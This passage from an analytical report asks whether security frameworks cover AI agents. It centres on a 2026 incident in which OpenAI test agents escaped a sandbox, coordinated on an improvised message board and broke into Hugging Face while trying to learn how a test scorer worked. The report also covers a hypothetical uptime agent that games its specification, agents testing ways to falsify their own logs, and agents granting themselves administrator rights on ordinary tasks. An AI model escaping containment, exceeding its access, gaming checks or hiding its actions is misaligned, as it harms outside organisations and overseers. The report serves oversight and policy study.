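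The practices are voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. They "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, which gives the operator of an ordinary server little assurance. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims exposed. The practices do tell developers to set up a channel for reports from outsiders and to coordinate with affected parties. But they are not mainly written for a company that an agent has broken into, and that company may not know whose agent it was.

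Guidance for everyone else is still at the planning stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report in November on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible "Part B" for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The accidental uptime agent would belong in Part B, which NIST has not yet committed to producing. The report warns that the usual stages of incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, and it sets no deadlines.

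Other work from the same autumn is similarly divided. In late October NIST published ten principles for managing the identities of agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that each agent should have its own identity, minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. The principles make the argument from reach a design rule by separating what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

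The draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released in November covers attacks on agents and sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Like ATLAS, it therefore leaves out harmful behaviour that arises without an attacker. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 18 December.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broadest case for relying on familiar protections in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions adopted them slowly. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. For safety, they would rather rely on measures borrowed from other fields, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege, than on getting a model's values right.

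Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever get much power. If a system took its instructions too literally, they argue, it would fail at small tasks first, and nobody would then trust it with large ones. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

The uptime agent is a difficult case for this argument because its failure looks like success. An operator who promotes agents on their record would see months without downtime and give this one more servers. Gradual trust filters out agents that fail visibly, but an agent that games its specification by definition performs well on whatever the operator measures. The argument works better if the trial period includes checks on things the agent was not told to optimise, as a careful employer would include for a new administrator.

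Scott Alexander, writing in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, replied that AI was an abnormal technology. Among other things, he disputed that adoption was slow, since individuals were already using chatbots at work, including in sensitive professions, without waiting for their institutions. Coding agents support his point, since Replit's agent and others could delete live databases because people had given them that access early and with few checks. But an immature normal technology would also be expected to cause such losses, and companies have responded in normal ways, by tightening permissions and adding confirmations.

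In a joint article of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, that alignment was unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. The last point is close to the Five Eyes agencies' restriction to low-risk tasks. People who disagree about much else in AI seem to accept that present safeguards are adequate only while the stakes are limited.

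### The scheduling agent

The uptime example shows when the argument from reach holds and when it doesn't. The table compares an agent that doesn't need to handle updates with one whose job is to schedule them.

| Safeguard | Agent that does not need control over updates | Agent that schedules updates |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevents the harm: the agent cannot change the settings | Does not prevent it: the agent needs the permission it misuses |
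| Isolation | Keeps any other mistake on one server | Little help, since the harm is on the server it must reach |
| Logging | Shows an attempt that failed | Shows a long series of postponements, each with a sensible reason |
| Reversible actions | Hardly needed | Work until an intruder arrives, but nobody can undo a theft of data |

NIST has met the same difficulty with least privilege in its work on agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that an agent may need many tools and sources of data, and that its behaviour may change as it gathers information. This makes it hard to say in advance what the least necessary access is. NIST asked whether permissions should adjust in real time, but adjusting them well would depend on the judgement of whoever or whatever decides what the agent needs.

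Human approval is the usual fallback, but it scales badly. If an agent manages 500 servers and asks to postpone two updates a week on each, it generates 1,000 requests a week. At one minute per request, a reviewer would spend nearly 17 hours on them, and would probably be approving by habit long before the end. If the reviewer checks only a sample, safety depends mainly on how reliable the agent is. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 1,000 decisions a week, 99.9% reliability would still allow one bad decision every week, and 99.999% would allow about one every two years.

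A fixed rule outside the model would work better than an alarm for missing updates, which would only report that the agent keeps postponing them. The operator could let the agent choose the hour of each update but have separate software force the update through after 14 days. This would stop the endless postponement with existing tools, and the rule is deterministic, as many of the replies to NIST recommended.

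However, the rule has a loophole, because many updates take effect only after a restart. The agent could install each update on time but put off the restart, so the server would count as updated while still running the old, vulnerable code. The operator could easily change the rule to check which version is running, but only after someone had noticed the loophole. The argument from reach was supposed to remove the need to predict what the agent would do, but in this case it does so only for harms the operator has already thought to define.

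Existing security principles are enough for an agent with a narrow job, and the operator can ignore the agent's motives. An agent with broad discretion needs a specification of the outcomes it must not cause, and security frameworks are much less useful for writing one.

### Whether current deployments meet the conditions

The case for sufficiency depends on three conditions: the tasks carry low stakes, the agent has limited access, and oversight works.

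The low-stakes condition does not hold, by the agencies' own account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin their guidance by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". They later tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. This advice is sound, but many of the organisations it is meant for already use agents for riskier tasks.

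Limits on access are often missing too. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in May 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the whole production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without user confirmation.

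The PocketOS case supports both sides of the argument. Standard security principles already forbid that permission, so the incident is not evidence that the principles are wrong. But it does show how safeguards can fail together. The excessive permission violated least privilege, and it also let the agent delete the backups that would have made the deletion reversible.

Surveys suggest that PocketOS is not unusual, though most of the figures come from companies with something to sell. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* reports an analysis by the security vendor Kiteworks with these results:

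- 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on what their agents were used for
- 60% could not quickly stop an agent that misbehaved
- 55% could not isolate AI systems from the rest of their network

If the same organisations answered all the questions, at least 23% could neither enforce such limits nor quickly stop an agent. IT Brew cites another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident related to an agent. That figure does not separate misaligned behaviour from attacks or ordinary errors, so it shows that control of agents is poor but not why.

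Following the frameworks' rules would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, so that incident does not show that the rules are wrong. This defence is less convincing for an organisation that needs agents to run something important. If the official advice amounts to "do not do that yet", the frameworks offer nothing to organisations that do it anyway, and there are evidently many of them.

Oversight differs from the other two conditions because the agent can affect it. Monitoring may work less well on an agent that behaves differently when watched. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, conceal vulnerabilities they have found, or act faster than people can follow. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems and preventing agents from writing to their own logs. Both measures apply existing practice to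 a new kind of insider, and both should work well against an agent of modest ability.

The tools for this are immature, though. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's workshop found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. They also doubted that isolating one machine would always contain an agent, because it may have access to many tools and connected services. Disconnecting the server would stop the uptime agent, but if it also held credentials for the company's cloud account, it might keep running there until somebody revoked them.

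The argument from reach assumes that the limits on an agent's reach hold. That is reasonable for most business software, because the agents in use are not trying to break out and would not get far if they did. The assumption is much less safe for the most capable agents, which their developers test on breaking into computers and which in 2026 broke out of the environments meant to contain them.

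## What did the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack tests the argument from reach because OpenAI had isolated and monitored the agents. It also tests the complaint that security frameworks overlook misaligned behaviour, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

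### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. In each task, the agent has to use a given vulnerability in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and other systems. It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

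Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

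The table combines the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and the three investigators.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another during training and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service that supplied them with software packages | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
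| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' credentials | The tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
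| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led OpenAI to investigate and connect the two cases |
| 21 July | | OpenAI named its models as the source |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. According to OpenAI, they extended their control from one server across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

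Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the intrusion to a system that uses a language model to sort security alarms. The company reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

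OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. An alarm about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not about Hugging Face, led to the discovery. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that weekend, the search for the attacker might have lasted much longer.

### What the agents wanted

Early accounts described the attack as a theft of test answers. OpenAI's August report also says the agents looked for solutions online instead of doing the tasks as intended. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marks the test.

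Their explanation starts with tasks that nobody could have solved as instructed, because the specified vulnerability did not lead to the flag. OpenAI's models had tried 198 of the 898 tasks many times without solving any of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, largely because they hoped that records of other test runs stored there would help them get past this check. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

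The two explanations overlap, since the agents did copy test data from Hugging Face, but they have different implications for defence. Removing the answers from reachable servers might stop a system that is looking for them. It might not stop one that is trying to learn how the scorer works, which could target almost anything connected with the test.

The evidence for METR's explanation is fairly good. The investigators had the reasoning the agents wrote during the attack, which is better evidence than a confession a user requests afterwards. The messages and the division of work on the board also fit the explanation. However, the records were so long that the investigators had to rely on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of them. Wijk and colleagues report that these assistants made errors and often sided with the agents they were reading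 about. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

The agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability, and in their written reasoning they often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. They had therefore not simply misunderstood it. The uptime agent, by contrast, may have broken only an unwritten rule. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

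This behaviour does not fit neatly into Trend Micro's three kinds of rogue AI. No attacker built or hijacked the agents, so the attack counts as accidental. But many agents joined after reading messages from others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments traceable to a single coordinating agent. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from other OpenAI agents working on the same test.

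### What the frameworks could have told Hugging Face

Hugging Face could recognise an intrusion without knowing any of this. The agents' actions fit established ATT&CK tactics, as this simplified comparison shows.

| ATT&CK tactic | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Initial access | Uploaded a harmful dataset to a service that processed it |
| Execution | Ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
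| Privilege escalation | Gained administrator rights |
| Credential access | Collected passwords and digital keys |
| Lateral movement | Used those keys to reach other internal systems |
| Exfiltration | Copied private data and code to outside locations |

A security team using ATT&CK would have had reason to watch for the activity in every row. Elastic, which sells detection software, matches each stage of the attack with detection rules that it says its products already contained. The comparison is partly an advertisement, but it supports the view that the intrusion itself used familiar methods.

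OWASP's risk lists and CWE also describe the danger of letting untrusted input run as code. Least privilege would have limited what the agents could do with each stolen key. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* identifies several weaknesses in Hugging Face's defences. One stored file of secrets contained 136 keys. The agents used a single key to register 181 devices without triggering an alarm. Hugging Face's systems had also blocked suspicious requests for several days, but nobody followed them up.

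Established advice could therefore have made the attack much smaller, whoever was behind it, but would have been less useful for predicting the attacker. Threat models usually begin with people who want money, secrets or disruption, and few would have included another company's AI agents looking for clues about their test scores. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it thought the attacker might have used either a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. It had not considered that the attack might come from OpenAI's own test, as it did.

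Knowing that the agents were OpenAI's would have changed the response. Hugging Face could revoke the agents' access, but only OpenAI could stop the tests that kept producing them. Unlike a conventional attacker, who has strong reasons to hide, OpenAI might have stopped the attack if someone had told it the agents were its own.

### What the frameworks could have told OpenAI

OWASP's Rogue Agents entry came closest to warning of the attack, and OpenAI's agents fitted its description well, including its description of concealment. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7% of the records they examined. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators.

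OpenAI had the isolation and monitoring that Sotiropoulos recommends for this risk, but its staff did not respond to the June alarm as they might have responded to an insider threat. They traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff still advised that the test could continue.

OpenAI does not explain that advice in detail. One plausible reason for it is that people can easily dismiss an alarm about hacking during a test that is meant to produce hacking. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' communication even after the July failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that several warnings came before the attack and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on them.

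OWASP's Excessive Agency entry would have pointed to another problem, the credentials that many agents shared for the package service. Agents could use these to leave messages without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new tests on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages in the same service. The shared credentials were a real weakness under least privilege, but removing them was not enough because the service still had a function that nobody had expected agents to use to leave messages.

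ATLAS would have been less useful, because the AI systems were the attackers, not the targets. OpenAI could use ATT&CK to recognise an intrusion, and its monitoring tool detected one in June. Neither matrix would have led the company to expect its own test agents to organise an attack on an outside organisation.

The vulnerability system worked for ordinary software flaws. Willison (2026) notes that the package service's maker used its release notes to list eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI. Other customers could then update their software. But those records do not describe the agents' tendency to look for such flaws when they are stuck. OpenAI dealt with that separately by stopping all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

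MITRE could add the attack on Hugging Face to ATT&CK fairly easily, since the techniques are real and well documented. Adding it to ATLAS with the top grade of evidence would be harder, because that grade requires a threat actor. MITRE would have to count the agents as one or change the rule. MITRE does investigate cases involving agents. Sundar (2026), for example, presented an ATLAS investigation of the agent OpenClaw in February, five months before this attack.

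Incident databases, by contrast, can record an attack without identifying a person who ordered it. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) records the break-in as harm caused by an autonomous AI agent.

OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is now adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan. Staff who receive a serious alarm must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The US agencies' definition of a control incident would probably have covered the agents' earlier takeover of the package service too, since neither OpenAI nor an attacker had directed it. But the agencies published that definition in October, so OpenAI's staff had no such official category in June.

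### Three readings from the security industry

In *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the SANS Internet Storm Center, a threat-monitoring service run by a security training company, calls the agents' techniques "mundane" but their autonomy new. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, blames poor oversight of the agents. Kaspersky, which sells security software, focuses on the mistakes at Hugging Face.

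| Analyst | Main lesson | How it treats the origin of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SANS Internet Storm Center | Isolate AI tests and check for less obvious routes out | An agent with too much freedom pursued a narrow goal |
| Recorded Future (vendor) | Limit and monitor agents, and require approval for consequential actions | OpenAI failed to control its agents |
| Kaspersky (vendor) | Isolate risky services, limit stored keys and act on alarms | Largely outside its analysis |

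All three recommend familiar defences. The two vendors have a commercial interest in telling companies to improve their monitoring, but much of their advice, such as storing fewer keys in one place, does not require a new product. Kaspersky's details also come from Hugging Face's account of the attack.

The SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's early statements as marketing until somebody corroborated them. That advice was sensible in July, but Hugging Face's detailed timeline and METR's investigation have since corroborated much of what OpenAI said. METR did not check how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

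Its reassurance about the models' abilities has held up less well. The SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that the strongest models solved roughly 10–20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI's figures imply that at least one of its models had produced a correct answer to 700 of the 898 tasks, or 78%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, and some of those answers may have involved cheating. But the 10–20% figure is a poor guide to what a large group of persistent agents can do.

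Kaspersky asks which security flaws let the attack succeed at Hugging Face. This is the right question for most companies, which cannot change how OpenAI trains its models. Because the analysis focuses on Hugging Face, it provides little evidence about whether the frameworks prepared OpenAI.

Recorded Future argues that when OpenAI switched off behavioural safeguards, it should have strengthened its other controls, such as network isolation and automatic shutdown. It also warns that a company's own agents may be a greater risk to it than an outside attacker's agents. This supports the moderate position that existing principles still apply to agents.

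However, if every successful escape is blamed on somebody applying the principles badly, no escape could ever count against the principles. A fairer test is whether a careful developer following the available guidance would have known what to do. Such a developer would mostly have known what to do about isolation, keys and alarms. The guidance was much less clear about agents that were supposed to work separately but cooperated, and about when hacking during a hacking test becomes an emergency.

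Others see a larger change. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot". This is compatible with the claim that the techniques were familiar, because defenders can recognise each step of an attack and still be alarmed that hundreds of agents organised it without being asked.

Schneier compares the case with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that escaped its author's control in 1988, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. The comparison shows that an attack without a malicious purpose is not entirely new. But Morris wrote his program to spread between computers, while OpenAI gave its agents a test and they chose the outside target themselves. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing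 there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face had to remove the agents from its servers whatever OpenAI intended, though intent may matter to a court.

### How far the case applies to other agents

The agents were working under unusual conditions. OpenAI had asked them to find and exploit vulnerabilities, switched off safeguards that would normally block such work, and given some of them enough computing time to continue for days. It had trained the main model to be highly persistent. Many of the tasks were impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

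OpenAI reports that in experiments after the attack, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from the company's own test. Even if the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part. They would have had far less help from one another, but it took only one agent to find the first way into Hugging Face.

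The offensive purpose of the test does not fully explain the agents' behaviour either, because agents acted similarly during ordinary tasks. OpenAI reports that on 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open some online files it needed, so it tried to attack the package service to reach the internet, but failed. During training, another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no way to do so. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it for completing the task.

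These cases resemble the uptime agent more than the attack on Hugging Face does, because the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. They also suggest how the behaviour could have developed, since rewarding a model each time it gets around an obstacle makes similar behaviour more likely. The evidence for them comes only from OpenAI, because METR's inquiry did not cover the model's training.

OpenAI was not the only developer with this kind of problem. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A configuration error is a familiar security problem, so that case more strongly supports the view that existing practice would be enough if people followed it. The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face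 Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said the incident involving the institute was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's test is unlikely to explain that part of the behaviour.

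## What do security frameworks leave out about catastrophic harm?

The attack on Hugging Face was serious but far from catastrophic. Security frameworks suit harm of that size fairly well but are poorly suited to much larger harm. The ceiling on CVSS scores is the most visible sign of this, though not the only one.

### Most of the victims are outsiders

Organisations use security frameworks to protect themselves. Even with a shared catalogue of flaws such as CVE, which anyone can read, each company decides whether to install a fix. Leaving that decision to the company works when it would bear most of the loss from neglecting a flaw, but in a catastrophe other people bear nearly all of the loss.

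In an invented example, a safeguard costs a company $2 million a year and prevents an accident with a 1% chance of happening each year. The accident would cost the company $100 million and everybody else $10 billion. The company's own expected loss is $1 million a year, so the safeguard looks like a waste of money. Including everybody else's losses raises the expected loss to $101 million a year, which makes the safeguard well worth buying. The company could assess its own risk competently and still wrongly reject the safeguard, because its assessment leaves out 99% of the damage. Liability law makes companies bear more of the damage they cause, but a company cannot pay out more than it has.

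The same inward view affects what outsiders learn. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be a fair description from OpenAI's side, but the wiki's owner presumably had an interest in being told.

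OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This would make everyone harder to attack, but a company like Hugging Face would have to pay to defend itself against somebody else's agents.

### The first case has no precedent

Security frameworks such as ATT&CK improve by collecting cases. Waiting for a first case does relatively little harm when the attack is a common one, because other potential victims can then prepare, but a catastrophe may leave no one else to prepare.

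A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of a catastrophe were 26% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of ten years without one, so a quiet decade cannot rule out a yearly risk that high at the usual 95% level of confidence. Near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face, add information, but mostly about the routes that nearly worked.

The dangers with the least evidence are hard to address, even in a policy written for unprecedented harm. OpenAI accepts in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers its models' most dangerous capabilities, that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. But it tracks a danger closely only if it can describe a plausible path to severe harm and measure the capabilities involved. A model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown does not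 yet qualify, so OpenAI lists it as a subject for research.

### Some losses are permanent

A normal incident response plan ends with recovery. The team removes the intruder, restores the data from a backup and fixes the flaw. Security teams accept that some attacks will succeed, which is sensible as long as they can repair the damage. But nobody can undo deaths or the release of a pathogen that has begun to spread. Stolen model weights are a less dramatic example, since their owner can't recall the copies.

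In *NIST RFI Response*, the Future of Life Institute's reply to the US request on agents, Mallah (2026) argues that assessments that ignore whether an agent's actions are reversible "will systematically underestimate consequences of failure". He also wants monitoring systems for higher-risk agents to be able to shut them down, because people may respond too slowly to an alert. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That is quick enough to catch an intrusion that lasts for days, but the alert could come too late if an agent can do permanent harm in ten minutes.

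Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the damage. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, irreversible sabotage generally means sabotage that goes unnoticed. Anthropic's main near-term concern is that AI systems that AI companies use in their own work could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Engineers who discovered this early could retrain the affected model, but after several generations they might have no trustworthy version to go back to.

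### Ten thousand copies of one model

Many AI agents run on the same few models. Even if a company tests one agent and finds that it rarely fails, the safety of a large fleet of them depends on whether the agents fail for separate reasons or for the same one.

In this example with invented numbers, customers around the world run 10,000 copies of the uptime agent, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. That averages one failure a day, whether or not the failures share a cause. In the first column below, the copies fail independently. In the second, all failures come from one shared cause, such as a new model version that treats every restart as unacceptable.

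| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | About 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail on the same day | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one such day in a year | Practically zero | About 3.6% |
| Chance of a whole year with no failures | Practically zero | About 96% |

Failures with separate causes are a steady nuisance that support staff can handle, but when a shared cause leads to failure, all 10,000 servers stop updating together, and an attacker who knows about it can break into all of them with the same exploit. The fleet with the shared cause is more dangerous, but it will probably go through its first year without a failure, so an operator who judges by track record would prefer it.

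Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If only 1% of each agent's risk came from the shared cause, the chance of losing the whole fleet on a given day would be one in a million, still far higher than an estimate based on independent agents.

Mallah warns that the total risk across agents sharing a model may be "orders of magnitude larger" than the risk of one agent. That would be true of any large fleet, but agents that share a model can also fail all at once, leaving nobody with enough staff or spare systems to cope.

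Security teams have dealt with shared failures before. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without any attacker. The CVE rules also cover shared code, and OWASP's list for agents includes failures that spread. But a CVSS base score does not rise with the number of copies in use, and Mallah objects that certifying agents one at a time will miss what they do together. Agents can also fail together by influencing one another, as happened when hundreds joined the attack on Hugging Face.

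### Whether this was ever their job

The people who maintain security frameworks could fairly reply that nobody designed these frameworks to cover catastrophes. Leaving out societal collapse doesn't make a list of software flaws less useful, and adding remote dangers could make it harder to use.

This reply does not settle the matter, because other policies for dealing with catastrophes rely heavily on ordinary security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes as the company's safeguard during research. If security teams do not know how to keep an agent in a sandbox, the catastrophe policy has the same gap. An organisation that follows the Five Eyes agencies' advice to handle AI security within established frameworks could also easily assume that those frameworks cover the worst cases.

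### Policies written for catastrophes

The leading AI developers have written their own policies for harm on this scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt further development at Critical until it has specified those safeguards.

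Misalignment is not one of the three categories, and enters mainly through the cyber category, where a model rated High needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to act alone for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The attack on Hugging Face followed much the same route.

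In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also treats loss of control as a separate category, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July fits that description.

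OpenAI sorts this risk into three tiers by what a model can do. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection, and at the third, monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement, and does not tie specific safeguards to any tier. Its general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The framework covers released models, but internal ones only "in some cases". Most of the agents involved in July ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

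The words "single incident" could also be hard to apply. If 10,000 agents at different companies each did $200,000 of damage because of the same fault, the total would be $2 billion. Whether that passes the threshold depends on whether it counts as one incident or 10,000.

Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of acting alone and covertly that it could plausibly commit sabotage. The sabotage must be of a kind that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold depends on the system's position as well as its ability, which is closer to how a security team thinks about an insider.

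The consequences of crossing the threshold are less definite. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen, based on monitoring, access limits, and evidence about the model's capabilities and tendencies. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its systems' capabilities, their tendencies and the remaining risk.

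Google DeepMind describes the approach to misalignment in its Frontier Safety Framework as exploratory. Its criteria are whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. The first safeguard is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning, which helps only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. The third version, from September 2025, extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

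The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could change that, and reassess the framework at least once a year.

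The policies differ most in who checks the result.

| Policy | Who decides | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The company may consult outside experts |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | A roughly yearly review of procedure, and a review of substance in some cases |
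| Google DeepMind | The company's own governance bodies | Largely left to the company |
| EU code | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluation, with some exceptions |

Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version leaves out important information. A model that crosses only the misalignment threshold does not trigger a review. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to ask for a review even when none is required.

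### Rules that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company replaced it with a substantially different policy in February 2026. The current text separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. The company still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

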